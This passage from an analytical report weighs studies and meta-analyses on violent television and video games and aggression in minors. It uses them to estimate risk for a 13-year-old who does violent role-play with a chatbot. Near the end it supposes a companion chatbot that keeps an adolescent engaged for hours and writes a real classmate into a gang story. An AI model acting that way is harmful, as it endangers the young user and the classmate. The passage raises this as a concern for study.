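Ybarra, Mitchell and Oppenheim (2022), in *Violent Media in Childhood and Seriously Violent Behavior in Adolescence*, did ask about content. In 2006 they surveyed 1,586 Americans aged 10 to 15, the closest match in age to the 13-year-old with the gang story, and asked how many of the programmes participants watched showed fighting, hurting, shooting or killing. Five and ten years later they asked about stabbings, shootings, armed threats and robberies, attacks that sent someone for medical care, and unwanted sexual contact.

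Those who had said "many" or more had 4.44 times the odds of serious violence five years later compared with the rest, and 3.51 times after adjustment. After ten years, the adjusted odds were 3.14 times as high. The adjustments covered violence already committed in 2006, a tendency to anger, friends in trouble with the police, and having seen one parent hit by a partner, but not income or how the parents treated the child.

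These are the largest adjusted associations with serious violence in this group of studies, but there are some reasons to doubt them. Only 56% of the sample responded after five years, and about half after ten. The adolescents reported both their own viewing and their own violence, so those who wanted to sound tough may have exaggerated both. Ybarra's team also found that exposure to violent online cartoons was associated with roughly half the odds of serious violence ten years later (p = 0.09), which they attributed to a statistical anomaly. They are probably right, but so few participants were violent that an anomaly could have inflated the television figure too.

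### Quebec, from preschool to 15

*Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (Pagani, Gilker Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent large study and reports some of the most cautious figures. It used data on 982 boys and 963 girls born in Quebec in 1997 and 1998. When the children were three and a half and again at four and a half, a parent, nearly always the mother, rated how often the child watched shows or films with "a lot of violence in them", from 0 (never) to 3 (often). By these reports, about 42% of the boys and 55% of the girls had never watched any, and only 3% of the boys and 1% of the girls watched often.

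At 15, the adolescents reported their own behaviour over the past year in an online questionnaire. Proactive aggression meant hitting or threatening people to get something, or without provocation. Reactive aggression meant hitting back. The "physical aggression" scale covered insults, mockery and online bullying as well as fights and weapons, so its name is misleading. Antisocial behaviour meant being questioned by police, arrested, taken to court, convicted or placed in a youth centre.

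| Outcome at 15 | Boys, β | Boys, b (standard error) | Girls, b (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive aggression | 0.065 | 0.045 (0.022) | −0.024 (0.024) |
| Reactive aggression | about 0.06 | 0.066 (0.035) | 0.036 (0.028) |
| "Physical" aggression | 0.074 | 0.264 (0.114) | −0.049 (0.114) |
| Antisocial behaviour | 0.076 | 0.076 (0.032) | 0.009 (0.027) |

In the table, *b* is the change in questionnaire points that goes with one step up the viewing scale. The confidence intervals printed beside the βs are for *b*. A β of 0.074 means 0.074 standard deviations, not the "7.4% unit increase" reported in the paper's text.

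The results for boys were statistically significant for every outcome except reactive aggression. Pagani and colleagues don't print a β for that outcome, but their other figures imply about 0.06, almost the same as for proactive aggression. The results therefore don't show that early viewing makes boys more likely to start fights but no more likely to hit back. None of the significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing, which for eight tests, four for each sex, requires a p-value below about 0.006. The smallest p-value was 0.013.

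None of the girls' coefficients was significant. But the evidence that girls differ from boys is weaker than the headline result suggests, because their coefficients differed significantly only for proactive aggression.

This study controls for more family characteristics than any of the others, including physical aggression at home, the parents' own antisocial history, maternal depression, hostile parenting, income and education. But the team reduced each one to yes or no, which loses much of the difference between a mildly and a severely troubled family. They measured earlier aggression at 18 months, two years before they first asked about viewing. In boys, this measure did not significantly predict any of the four outcomes at 15, so adjusting for it removes very little confounding.

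Boys who were more aggressive at 18 months later watched more violent television (β = 0.077), as did boys whose parents had an antisocial history (β = 0.103) or who lived with physical aggression at home (β = 0.098). The link between early aggression and later viewing was about as strong as the link between viewing and aggression at 15.

### Places where television came late

Some communities received television years after their neighbours, and comparing the two groups avoids the problem that families choose how much their children watch. The best-known case is a Canadian town that Tannis Williams and her colleagues called Notel. They compared it with Unitel, which had one public channel, and Multitel, which also had American channels. Observers watched children during free play in the schoolyard, and teachers and classmates rated them. In the two years after television arrived, verbal and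 physical aggression rose among children in Notel but not in the other two towns.

That finding rests on 45 children, or 15 in each town if they were spread evenly. With groups of 15, only a change of about one standard deviation would reliably reach statistical significance. A rise that large is several times what the long-term studies would predict, so something else in Notel may have contributed. The US Federal Trade Commission's *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media* notes two more results that complicate the finding. Children in Unitel were as aggressive as those in Multitel, although Unitel had no American channels. In those two towns, the amount of television children watched at the start also did not predict their aggression two years later. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a British charity, published this summary of Notel: "Some children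 were adversely affected, most were not."

St Helena, an island in the South Atlantic, got television in the 1990s. Helena Hird, of Britain's commercial television regulator at the time, said in 2002 that the island's children had not become more aggressive, possibly because they lived in close-knit communities where adults supervised them carefully.

Karen Hennigan and her colleagues compared American cities that received television early with similar cities that received it later. Larceny, meaning theft without force, rose more where television had arrived. Anderson and colleagues suggest that advertisements may have made people want more than they could afford, which would have nothing to do with violent programmes.

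Brandon Centerwall made the boldest claim of this kind, that television substantially increases violence, including homicide. He based it on South Africa, which had no television until 1976. The country's rate of violence stayed level through the 1960s and rose after television arrived, while rates in the United States and Canada had already climbed during the 1960s. Critics replied that he had ignored the social changes in South Africa at the time. The Soweto uprising also began in 1976. Edward Donnerstein and Daniel Linz added that his comparison can't separate the effects of violent drama from those of violence on the news.

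These findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. A town can have more shoving in the schoolyard without having more theft, and we can't infer much about homicide from either. Television also brought advertising, news and evenings indoors as well as violent programmes, and it reached places with very different amounts of adult supervision. Each comparison involves few communities, so a single local change can look like an effect of television or hide a real one. St Helena is therefore weak evidence against a small effect, and Notel is weak evidence for a large one. Anderson and colleagues, who are convinced that violent television causes aggression, concede that these studies "do not provide much corroborative support".

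### What survives adjustment

Most of the long-term studies still find an association after adjustment. It is about 0.07 for the Quebec boys and above 0.25 for the Columbia County boys, but small or absent for the NBC children and the Quebec girls. The Quebec boys' figure may be lower partly because Pagani and colleagues measured the family more fully, but they also asked about younger children and used a cruder measure of viewing.

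An association as small as 0.07 could come entirely from imperfect adjustment. Suppose that violent programmes have no effect, and that a child's underlying hostility correlates at 0.30 with violent viewing and at 0.50 with later aggression. Viewing and later aggression will then correlate at 0.15. If researchers could measure hostility perfectly, adjusting for it would bring β down to zero. If only 60% of the variation in their measure reflects real hostility and the rest is error, both correlations with it shrink by a factor of √0.6, to 0.232 and 0.387:

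$$\beta = \frac{0.15 - 0.232 \times 0.387}{1 - 0.232^2} \approx 0.06$$

That is nearly the Quebec result, even with no effect of television. Error in the measure of viewing instead makes the coefficient smaller. If half of the variation in a mother's answers is error, a true β of 0.10 will show up as about 0.07. Nobody can tell from the coefficient alone which error is larger.

The experiments show that violent films can make children more aggressive for a while, which makes a small lasting effect somewhat more plausible than the long-term studies alone would. The case is weaker for criminal violence, because the range of the New Zealand estimate includes zero and the much larger American estimate comes from a sample that had lost about half its members. The evidence is also weaker that the effect comes from violent content rather than long hours in front of a screen.

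The psychologist assessing the 13-year-old has at least as much reason to ask about the family as about the role-play. Among the Quebec boys, parents' antisocial history predicted trouble with the police and courts at 15 more strongly than violent television did (β of about 0.12 versus 0.076).

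## Putting a size on the television effect

Reviewers who pooled the research on media violence have reported average correlations with aggression from 0.08 to 0.31. They drew on much of the same literature but included different studies, counted different behaviour as aggression and made different corrections.

### The highest average

The figure of 0.31 comes from Paik and Comstock (1994), in *The effects of television violence on antisocial behavior*, a meta-analysis of 217 studies published between 1957 and 1990. Cliff (2026), in *Smoke and mirrors*, calls it the highest estimate he could find in this field. Anderson and colleagues break it down by type of study and severity of outcome:

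| Type of study and outcome | Tests pooled | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, all outcomes | 432 | 0.38 |
| Experiments, physical violence against a person | 71 | 0.32 |
| Surveys, all aggression | 410 | 0.19 |
| Surveys, physical aggression against a person | 200 | 0.20 |
| Criminal violence against a person | 32 | 0.13 |

Weighting the experiments and surveys by their number of tests gives an average of about 0.29, close to the published 0.31, so the published figure is largely an average of two different quantities. The experiments measured what people did between a few minutes and a few days after watching a film, while the surveys compared children's viewing habits with their aggression at the same time. The survey figure is more relevant to a habit, such as the 13-year-old's daily hour of role-play, though it is weaker evidence of cause.

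The number of tests also makes the evidence look larger than it is. The experiments and surveys together supplied 842 tests from at most 217 studies, or nearly four per study, so many of the tests must have used the same participants.

The criminal violence figure is hard to interpret. Anderson and colleagues discuss it with the experiments, but no experimenter could ethically provoke a serious assault, so the studies behind it must have used other designs or milder substitutes. The drop to 0.13 may also be partly because correlations with rare outcomes tend to be small, even when the cause is strong.

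### Children and adults

Bushman and Huesmann (2006), in *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression*, pooled studies of children and adults that covered television, films, video games, music and comic books. They analysed aggressive behaviour separately from aggressive thoughts, angry feelings, physical arousal and helping. The average effect size for aggressive behaviour was about 0.19. That figure is for violent media in general, and the studies behind it did not all control for the same variables.

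Short-term effects were larger in adults and long-term effects were larger in children, as Bushman and Huesmann had predicted. In their theory, a violent scene briefly activates ideas the viewer already holds, and adults have had longer to acquire them, while children learn new ones more easily. The result supports their theory, but the adults and children mostly took part in different studies. Experimenters usually gave students a chance to deliver shocks or noise and watched younger children play, so some of the apparent age difference may come from how aggression was measured.

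The dividing line was age 18, so the 13-year-old is in the same group as preschoolers. The result is a reason to take long-term effects on minors seriously, but it does not show how large they are in early adolescence.

### Criminal violence on its own

*Effects of Media Violence Exposure on Criminal Aggression* (Savage and Yancey, 2008) examined only criminal aggression, using 26 independent samples from English-language scholarly journals. Neither the experiments nor the aggregate studies, which compare exposure and crime rates across whole populations, showed a positive association on average. The longitudinal results were more ambiguous. In the aggregate study most relevant to crime policy, more exposure to media violence was associated with lower rates of violent crime.

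That last result tells us little about individuals, since a population can watch more violence and commit less of it for many unrelated reasons. The experiments can't help much either, for the ethical reason already given. We therefore have to rely mostly on the longitudinal studies, which include very few violent participants. Suppose that 5% of 500 adolescents commit a serious violent act, and that the heavier-viewing half has a 50% higher risk than the lighter-viewing half. We would then expect 15 violent adolescents in the heavier-viewing half and 10 in the lighter-viewing half, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

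Savage and Yancey concluded that researchers had yet to establish a link with serious violence, which is a fair reading of 26 samples and a weaker claim than saying there is no link. But it weakens the claim by Huesmann and Taylor (2006), in *The role of media violence in violent behavior*, that media violence increases "real-world violence and aggression", which treats the evidence for both as equally good.

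### Correcting for unpublished results

Ferguson and Kilburn (2009) reported the lowest of these averages, 0.08, in *The Public Health Risks of Media Violence*. They pooled peer-reviewed articles on violent media and aggressive behaviour, and corrected the average for publication bias. They reported that both publication bias and poor measures of aggression had inflated the results, and concluded that the evidence did not show a significant risk to public health.

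Publication bias can easily inflate an estimate this much without anyone falsifying data. Suppose the true correlation is 0.08 and every study has 100 participants. A study then reaches statistical significance only if it finds a correlation of about 0.20 or more, and about one in eight studies will. If journals publish all the significant studies and one in five of the rest, the average published correlation will be about 0.13. If they publish only the significant ones, it will be about 0.24, three times the true value.

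A reviewer has to infer the missing studies. Corrections usually assume that chance affects small studies more, so their results should scatter widely and evenly around those of the large ones. If small studies with weak results seem to be missing, the reviewer estimates what they would have found and recalculates the average.

This correction can be too large. In media research, small studies are often laboratory experiments and large ones are often surveys. An experiment may find a larger effect because the violent film has just ended and the researcher is watching closely. The correction would treat that real difference as a sign of missing studies. Ferguson and Kilburn also relied on peer-reviewed articles, so they left out theses and other unpublished work that might have shown directly what was missing.

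The bias may also vary between outcomes. *Violent Media and Hostile Appraisals*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies with 10,410 participants, found a correlation of 0.20 between violent media and hostile appraisals (a tendency to see hostility in what other people do), with no evidence of publication bias. This result does not support a figure of 0.20 for behaviour, because a child can suspect a classmate of hostility without hitting anyone. The behavioural average clearly needs some correction, and 0.08 is a plausible corrected figure, though it could be too high or too low.

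### Weak measures and missing controls

In 2003 Anderson and colleagues called the scientific debate "essentially over". Jonathan Freedman, who had counted the experiments and found most unpersuasive, wrote four years later that "the debate is not over", as Oleck (2007) reported in *TV Violence Doesn't Lead to Aggressive Kids, Study Says*. Both sides accept that the published correlations are mostly positive, but they disagree about how much of the average correlation would remain if researchers had measured aggression well and adjusted for all the important confounders.

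Part of the critics' complaint about measurement is that researchers can choose how to score aggression. A researcher who lets participants blast someone with noise can score the loudness, the length, the first blast, the average blast or the number of very loud ones. If there is no true effect, a single measure will show a significant increase in aggression 2.5% of the time. With five unrelated measures, at least one will do so about 12% of the time, and the researcher may report only that one. Scores from the same noise blasts are correlated, so the real figure is somewhat lower. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Ferguson and Kilburn (2010) make the same complaint about unstandardised measures in video game research.

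Their other complaint is that reviewers pool raw correlations. Ferguson (2009), in *An Effect Size Primer*, argues that adjusted coefficients can be more accurate. His example is sex, since boys play more violent video games than girls and are more aggressive. The same problem could affect television research. If being a boy correlates at 0.30 with both violent viewing and aggression, adjusting for sex lowers a raw correlation of 0.19 to about 0.11. This objection doesn't apply to every study, because many of the best-known long-term studies analysed boys and girls separately. They still found positive associations in some groups, including the Quebec boys.

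Anderson and colleagues cite a pooled longitudinal correlation of 0.17, from 42 tests with almost 5,000 participants, which is only slightly below the survey average. This is evidence against reverse causation as the main explanation, but not against confounding.

The two complaints apply to different parts of the evidence. Missing controls can inflate the effects found in surveys, but not in experiments with random assignment. Flexible scoring can inflate the results of noise-blast experiments and is less of a problem in playroom studies where observers count blows without knowing which film the children saw. The 1991 meta-analysis of free play found a difference of 0.27 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13. The critics are therefore probably right that the published averages are too high, but their stronger suggestion that poor methods explain nearly everything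 fits the surveys better than the observed play.

### Why smoking is a poor comparison

The comparison with tobacco is older than any of these meta-analyses. *A History of Panic Over Entertainment Technology* (Ferguson and Faye, 2018) reports that when the US Surgeon General's office commissioned research on television violence in 1969, it modelled the project on its advisory committee on smoking, hoping for an equally firm conclusion.

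The statistical version dates from 2001, when Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson published a chart of correlations in *Media Violence and the American Public*. The correlation was about 0.4 for smoking and lung cancer and about 0.3 for media violence and aggression. Calcium and bone mass, homework and school achievement, and several other pairs had lower correlations. By 2009 the American Academy of Pediatrics was describing the link between media violence and aggression as nearly as strong as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

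Cliff traced the smoking figure to a study from 1950. He also found that the 0.1 for homework was the correlation for social studies, the lowest in a list that reached 0.22 for mathematics. He suggests replacing the smoking figure with 0.753, from a 2025 paper. But no other smoking study would fix the comparison, because a correlation with a disease depends heavily on how common the disease is in the sample.

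When both variables are yes or no, the correlation (often written φ) is

$$\varphi = \frac{(p_1 - p_0)\sqrt{s(1-s)}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where *s* is the share of people who smoke, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of smokers and non-smokers who get the disease, and *p* is the share of everyone who gets it. The American Cancer Society estimate that Ferguson quotes is that male smokers are about 23 times as likely to develop lung cancer as male non-smokers. Suppose that half the men in a study smoke, and that over some years 2.3% of the smokers and 0.1% of the non-smokers develop it. The correlation is only 0.10. If researchers follow the men for longer, until the shares are 23% and 1%, it rises to 0.34. If they instead recruit equal numbers of men with and without lung cancer, as the design of the early hospital studies roughly required, it is about 0.52. Smoking is equally dangerous in all three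 calculations.

Ferguson's own example is the trial of the Salk polio vaccine. Polio developed in 115 of 201,229 unvaccinated people and in 33 of 200,745 vaccinated ones, a risk about 3.5 times as high without the vaccine. The correlation was 0.011. A vaccine that prevented every case would have reached only 0.017, since almost nobody in the trial caught the disease in either group. (Ferguson proposes an alternative calculation that gives 0.744, but it counts only people expected to fall ill as having met the virus, although most people infected with polio have no symptoms.)

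Anderson and colleagues make a similar comparison with aspirin. Researchers stopped a major trial early because aspirin was preventing heart attacks so well, although it explained only about 0.1% of the variation in who had one. That figure is small mainly because few participants had heart attacks, so it can't be used to judge whether an effect that explains 0.1% of the variation in questionnaire scores would be worth preventing.

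Aggression scores have no natural unit, so a rise of 0.2 standard deviations may mean a few more insults in one study and a few more punches in another. Random errors in the answers lower the correlation between viewing and aggression, while asking the same person about both can raise it. Rarity doesn't limit the correlation, because every child has a score.

The two relations are easier to compare as risks. If we take the chart's figure for media violence at face value, as a correlation of 0.31 between two bell-shaped scales, and call the most aggressive 5% of children highly aggressive, about 7.5% of the heavier-viewing half would be highly aggressive, against 2.5% of the lighter-viewing half. That is three times the risk, compared with 23 times for the smokers. If a researcher recorded only which half each child was in and whether the child was highly aggressive, the correlation among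 the same children would drop from 0.31 to about 0.11.

### From a correlation to a child's risk

The same assumptions give a risk for an individual child. Let exposure and aggression both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of *r* between them. For a child whose exposure is *x* standard deviations above average, aggression is on average *rx* standard deviations above the mean, and the remaining spread is √(1 − *r*²). The top 5% starts 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of being in it is

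$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.645 - rx}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With *x* = 1 and *r* = 0.19, the fraction is 1.455 / 0.982, or 1.48, and about 6.9% of the curve lies above that point.

| Correlation | Average exposure | One standard deviation above | Two standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| 0.19 | 4.7% | 6.9% | 9.9% |
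| 0.31 | 4.2% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The chance for a child with average exposure falls below 5% as the correlation rises, because heavier viewers make up more of the top group. The 6.9% should therefore be compared with 4.7%. Out of 100 children one standard deviation above average in exposure, about seven would be highly aggressive, which is about two more than among 100 children with average exposure.

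These percentages show the effect of viewing only if viewing causes aggression. If conflict at home produces both, the 6.9% still correctly describes children who watch that much, and it would help a school decide whom to check on. But taking the programmes away would not lower the figure to 4.7%. The percentages are also approximate, because real aggression scores are usually lopsided, with most children near zero and a few far above.

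### Small effects on many children

Bushman, Huesmann and Anderson argue that a small effect matters when almost every child is exposed, and the same model can estimate how much. If violent viewing fell by one standard deviation among a million children, and the effect were causal, the number above the old cut-off for high aggression would fall from 50,000 to about 43,000 with an effect of 0.07, or to about 33,000 with an effect of 0.19. Even the lower estimate would justify some effort if reducing exposure were cheap. But such a large reduction would be hard to achieve across a whole population, and the calculation is invalid if the correlation comes from confounding.

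Anderson and colleagues use baseball to illustrate how small effects could accumulate within a child. Robert Abelson asked psychologists at Yale how much of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit comes from differences in skill. Their median guess was 25%, and the correct answer is about 0.3%. Yet over 500 times at bat the luck largely averages out, and skill would account for about 60% of the variation in batting averages:

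$$\frac{500 \times 0.003}{1 + 499 \times 0.003} \approx 0.60$$

The analogy works for an experiment that shows one film once, if the effects of separate films add up. It works much less well for long-term studies. These already compare children with different viewing habits, often over several years, and measure aggression across many occasions, so their results should already include most of the accumulation. Anyone who takes a longitudinal estimate of 0.07 and says it will build up over time risks counting the same process twice.

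Ferguson suggests a correlation of 0.20 as the minimum for practical importance, though he warns against applying it rigidly. A fixed cut-off works poorly in this dispute because a legislator considering a million children and a psychologist considering one can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same correlation of 0.10.

### A working range

A defensible range for the effect of television violence on ordinary aggression in minors is a correlation or standardised coefficient of 0.07 to 0.19. This range is a judgement about which estimates deserve weight, not a confidence interval.

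The lower end is close to two estimates reached by different methods. Pagani and colleagues found about 0.07 for the Quebec boys after adjusting for many family characteristics, and Ferguson and Kilburn found 0.08 after correcting for publication bias. The true effect could be smaller than either, since imperfect adjustment alone could produce the Quebec figure. But the experiments on observed play make it less likely that television violence has no effect, at least in the short term.

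The upper end of the range, 0.19, is the average for aggressive behaviour in Bushman and Huesmann's meta-analysis and for surveys in Paik and Comstock's. Both averages probably overstate the causal effect, since family background and selective publication inflate them. The true effect could still be near 0.19 if poor measurement has lowered the estimates as much as confounding has raised them. The range excludes 0.31 because that average depends heavily on behaviour measured soon after a film.

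When a calculation needs a single value, 0.10 is a reasonable choice. It is nearer the lower end of the range because the known biases in the published averages mostly inflate them. For the 13-year-old, still assumed to be two standard deviations above average in exposure, it gives a 7.3% chance of being among the most aggressive 5%, compared with 4.9% at average exposure. The ends of the range give 6.6% and 9.9%. None of these figures should be used for criminal violence, because the 26 samples that Savage and Yancey found don't support a usable estimate.

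## Checking whether taking part matters more than watching

The forecast for the 13-year-old counts an hour of role-play as equal to an hour of viewing. The forecast could be too low, because the adolescent, unlike a viewer, decides whom the gang enforcer attacks. Researchers faced the same question about video games a generation ago. They had decades of television studies but only a few dozen studies of games, so they used the television findings to predict the effects of games. Later studies make it possible to check that prediction.

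### Why games looked more dangerous

In 2000 the psychologists Anderson and Dill gave three reasons to expect violent games to do more harm than violent television. First, players identify with the attacker, since in a first-person game they see the world through that character's eyes. In an earlier experiment, viewers told to identify with an aggressor on screen had become more aggressive than other viewers. Second, players choose to attack and then carry out the attack, which rehearses it. Third, games reward violence, which might teach it more effectively and keep people playing.

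There were also reasons to expect violent games to have weaker effects than violent television. Sherry (2001) pointed out in *The Effects of Violent Video Games on Aggression* that game violence tended to be abstract, and that television researchers had found stronger effects from realistic violence. In one early game study, the violence consisted of dots blowing up lines.

Anderson and Dill's own experiment couldn't test the prediction because it had no television group. Students played either Wolfenstein 3D, a shooting game, or Myst, a non-violent one. In a second session about a week later, they played again and then set noise blasts for a nonexistent opponent. The experimenters scored the loudness and length of the blasts separately after wins and after losses. Only one of these four scores differed significantly between the games. The Wolfenstein players set longer blasts after losing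 a round (d = 0.31). Converting the published logarithms gives typical lengths for those blasts of about 0.91 seconds for Wolfenstein and 0.77 for Myst. Anderson and Dill had a reason to expect the clearest difference after a provocation, but one significant score out of four is weak evidence.

### The first averages

Sherry pooled 25 studies and found an average correlation of 0.15 between violent games and aggression, or d = 0.30. He compared this with Paik and Comstock's d of 0.65 for television and concluded that games had the smaller effect.

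In surveys, however, the average effects are similar, at 0.16 for games and 0.19 for television. The difference is in the experiments, which averaged 0.11 for games and 0.38 for television. Crude early games may explain some of this gap, as may differences in how experimenters measured aggression. Sherry's average for games was only 0.09 for behaviour, compared with 0.19 for questionnaires about hostility and the like. Games did not have a larger effect than television in any of these comparisons.

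Sherry found larger effects in newer studies, which suggested that games would become more harmful as they became more realistic. He also found smaller effects after longer play, but that pattern depended heavily on two studies of Mortal Kombat. One reported a correlation of about 0.9 among 30 students after ten minutes of play, and the other reported 0.05 among 64 students after 75 minutes. A correlation of 0.9 is hard to believe for ten minutes of any game, so the pattern doesn't show that longer sessions are safer.

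*Violent Virtual Video Games and Hostile Thoughts* (Tamborini, Eastin and colleagues, 2004) reports that Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman's meta-analysis, also from 2001, found a correlation of 0.19 between violent video games and aggressive behaviour. That matches the survey average for television. In the experiments, the average was 0.41 when participants could attack an object and 0.14 when they could attack a person.

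Anderson led a larger meta-analysis in 2010, which called violent games a causal risk factor for aggression and found an average effect of 0.18 in experiments on aggressive behaviour. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed its data in 2017. They concluded that publication bias had inflated the experimental results and that the effect on behaviour was very small after correction, although the survey correlations held up well. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) also argues that publication bias had made researchers too confident about short-term effects.

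### Playing and watching the same game

Comparing averages for two media leaves many differences uncontrolled, including the decade and the kind of violence. In a better test, one person plays a game while another watches it.

*Experimental Study of the Differential Effects of Playing Versus Watching Violent Video* (Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken, 2008) compared playing a violent game with watching one, in 57 Dutch children aged 10 to 13. In each group of three, one child played the fighting game Tekken for 15 minutes, one watched it on a screen, and one played Crash Bandicoot, a non-violent game. Classmates later reported who had hit, threatened, teased or gossiped about others during free play, and whether they had meant it as a joke.

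Boys who had played Tekken were more aggressive than boys who had watched it, as predicted. But only 8 boys played and 10 watched, and the players were not significantly more aggressive than the boys who had played Crash Bandicoot. Playing any game, with its frustrations, may have mattered more than the violence. The experiment had no group watching a non-violent game, which would have helped to separate the effect of playing from the effect of violence. Among girls, the three groups did not differ significantly. Polman and colleagues conclude that games appear to have a bigger effect than televised violence, but 18 boys are weak evidence for that, especially as three earlier comparisons had found no difference.

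Tamborini and colleagues ran a larger test with 182 students. Some played the shooting game Duke Nukem 3D, either on an ordinary computer or with a virtual-reality headset and a toy gun. Others watched someone else's game, or a recording of a snowboarding game. After five minutes the students wrote down whatever was on their minds, and coders counted the hostile words. After a second session the students rated how present they had felt in the game.

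| Condition | Feeling of presence (1–7) | Hostile thoughts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Played in virtual reality | 3.84 | 3.28 |
| Played on an ordinary computer | 4.14 | 2.89 |
| Watched the violent game | 3.13 | 3.50 |
| Watched the snowboarding game | 2.95 | 0.61 |

Playing made students feel more present, but the players did not list more hostile thoughts than those who watched the violent game. Students who felt more present were no more hostile either, which counts against the idea that immersion makes games harmful. The coders treated any reference to destruction or physical harm as hostile, so students may have scored as hostile just for describing the game. That could explain the low score for the snowboarding game, but not why players and watchers scored about the same. A test of behaviour, in which students could harm a research assistant's job prospects by rating him badly, also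 showed no difference between the groups. Most students gave him close to full marks, so the test was not sensitive.

Two experiments with male students favour the prediction. In *Do video games exert stronger effects on aggression than film?* (2012), 102 students played a violent game, watched recorded play or watched comparable film scenes. The players showed larger increases in aggressive feelings, aggressive thoughts and physical arousal. Identification with the character did not explain the difference. *Identification Matters*, an experiment with 169 students, found that identification did play a role, but only when the game was violent. Both results concern states of mind just after playing. They make it plausible that taking part adds to the short-term effect, but they do not show that players go on to hit more people than viewers do.

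### Following players for months and years

Sherry had found no long-term studies of games to include. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 of them, with more than 17,000 participants and average ages ranging from 9 to 19 across the studies. The researchers counted only physical aggression and adjusted for how aggressive the participants already were. The average coefficient was 0.113, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.098 to 0.128. It fell to about 0.08 when they adjusted for other factors.

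Jay Hull, one of the three, argued in Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?* that an effect this small matters. He cited one of his earlier studies, which had a coefficient of 0.083. Over eight months, 9% of the children who often played violent games went to the principal's office for fighting, compared with 4.8% of those who rarely did. But a coefficient of 0.083 implies a smaller gap. If about 7% of all the children were sent to the office for fighting, the bell-curve model used for television gives about 5.8% for a child one standard deviation below average in violent play and 8.0% for a child one standard deviation above. To produce Hull's figures, the two groups would have to be about four standard deviations apart in violent play. Some of the gap he reported therefore probably comes from other differences between the children.

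Drummond and colleagues repeated the meta-analysis in 2020 with 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They objected that Prescott's team had missed several studies and had sometimes used larger effects than the original papers reported. Their average effect was 0.059 (0.034 to 0.084). Christopher Ferguson, the third author, is a long-standing critic of this research, yet his team's figure is only about 0.02 below the adjusted one from Prescott's team. The two teams disagree mainly about whether such a number reflects a real effect of games or remaining flaws in the studies.

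Drummond's team has some evidence that flawed methods inflated the effects. Studies that followed more good practices, such as standardised measures of aggression and independent ratings of game violence, found smaller effects. In the best of them, the average effect was 0.012, which could easily be zero, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Effects were also no larger over longer periods, although they should be if harm builds up. Newer studies found smaller effects than older ones, even though games had become far more graphic. Better methods may have hidden a growing effect, but these results don't support the forecast that more realistic games would be more harmful.

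Preregistration commits researchers to an analysis plan before they see the results, which prevents them from choosing the analysis that suits them. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein preregistered a 2019 survey of British adolescents aged 14 and 15, close in age to the 13-year-old. They used carers' reports of the adolescents' aggression and official ratings of the games, and found no link between violent games and aggression. Drummond and colleagues say that most of the 10 to 12 preregistered studies of violent games published by 2020 also found no link.

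These results make a large effect of taking part unlikely. If playing had twice the effect of watching, the long-term game studies should average about 0.14, even using the lowest credible television estimate of 0.07. That is above the upper end of Prescott's interval, even before the further adjustments. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies cover different generations and measure exposure differently, but those differences would have to be large to hide a doubling.

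### Two months of Grand Theft Auto

Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, randomly assigned 90 adults to three groups for eight weeks. One group played Grand Theft Auto V, a crime game that rewards violence, for an average of 35 hours. Another played The Sims 3, a non-violent life simulation, for an average of 32 hours. The third played nothing. Participants took tests of aggression, empathy, mood and self-control before the eight weeks, just after them and two months later.

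The researchers ran 208 comparisons. Chance alone would make about ten of them significant. Eight were, and three of those pointed towards harm. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Only 25 people in the Grand Theft Auto group and 24 in the Sims group completed the trial. With groups that small, it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a true effect of r = 0.18 on any one measure. (Kühn and colleagues estimated a much higher chance, but a direct calculation for the two groups, using their correlation of 0.68 between repeated scores, does not support this.) Still, if the game had affected most of the measures that strongly, far more than three comparisons should have shown harm. The trial is therefore good evidence against a broad, moderate effect but poor evidence against a small one. Its participants were also aged 18 to 45 and had played few or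 no games in the previous six months, so it can't settle how the game would affect a 13-year-old.

### The dispute in 2026

Bushman and Ferguson still disagreed when they spoke to Scientific American for *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence*, published before the release of Grand Theft Auto VI. Bushman said violent games make players numb to violence, but that violent media are "not even the most important risk factor" for aggression. He thought the most important was probably provocation. Ferguson said games can upset people, but that the feeling soon passes because the game doesn't matter to them.

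The US violent crime rate fell by 49% between 1993 and 2022, while violent games became commonplace. Ferguson considers this hard to reconcile with a harmful effect, and Bushman argues that crime would have fallen further without the games. National figures can't show which of them is right, but they make it unlikely that violent games caused a large increase in serious violence.

### Applying the result to role-play

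On this evidence, the 13-year-old's part in writing the story is not a good reason to raise the television estimate of 0.10. Players of violent games also choose their attacks, often from the attacker's point of view, but the long-term studies of games found effects near or below the bottom of the television range.

How long an adolescent spends with a chatbot is separate from how much harm each hour does. Anderson and Dill worried that games would be addictive, but a coefficient for a given amount of exposure doesn't measure how much exposure people seek out. If a chatbot keeps an adolescent engaged for three hours a day instead of one, the forecast of harm should rise, even if each hour does no more harm than an hour of television.

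The game studies also can't show what happens when the other character holds a conversation. Duke Nukem's enemies shoot at every player, regardless of what is happening in the player's life. A companion chatbot can put a real classmate into the gang story after the adolescent complains about him, or respond as a friend to a confession of loneliness. Kühn and colleagues found no change in depression or anxiety after two months of playing Grand Theft Auto, but the participants weren't confiding in the game.

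## Comparing how television and chatbots could cause harm

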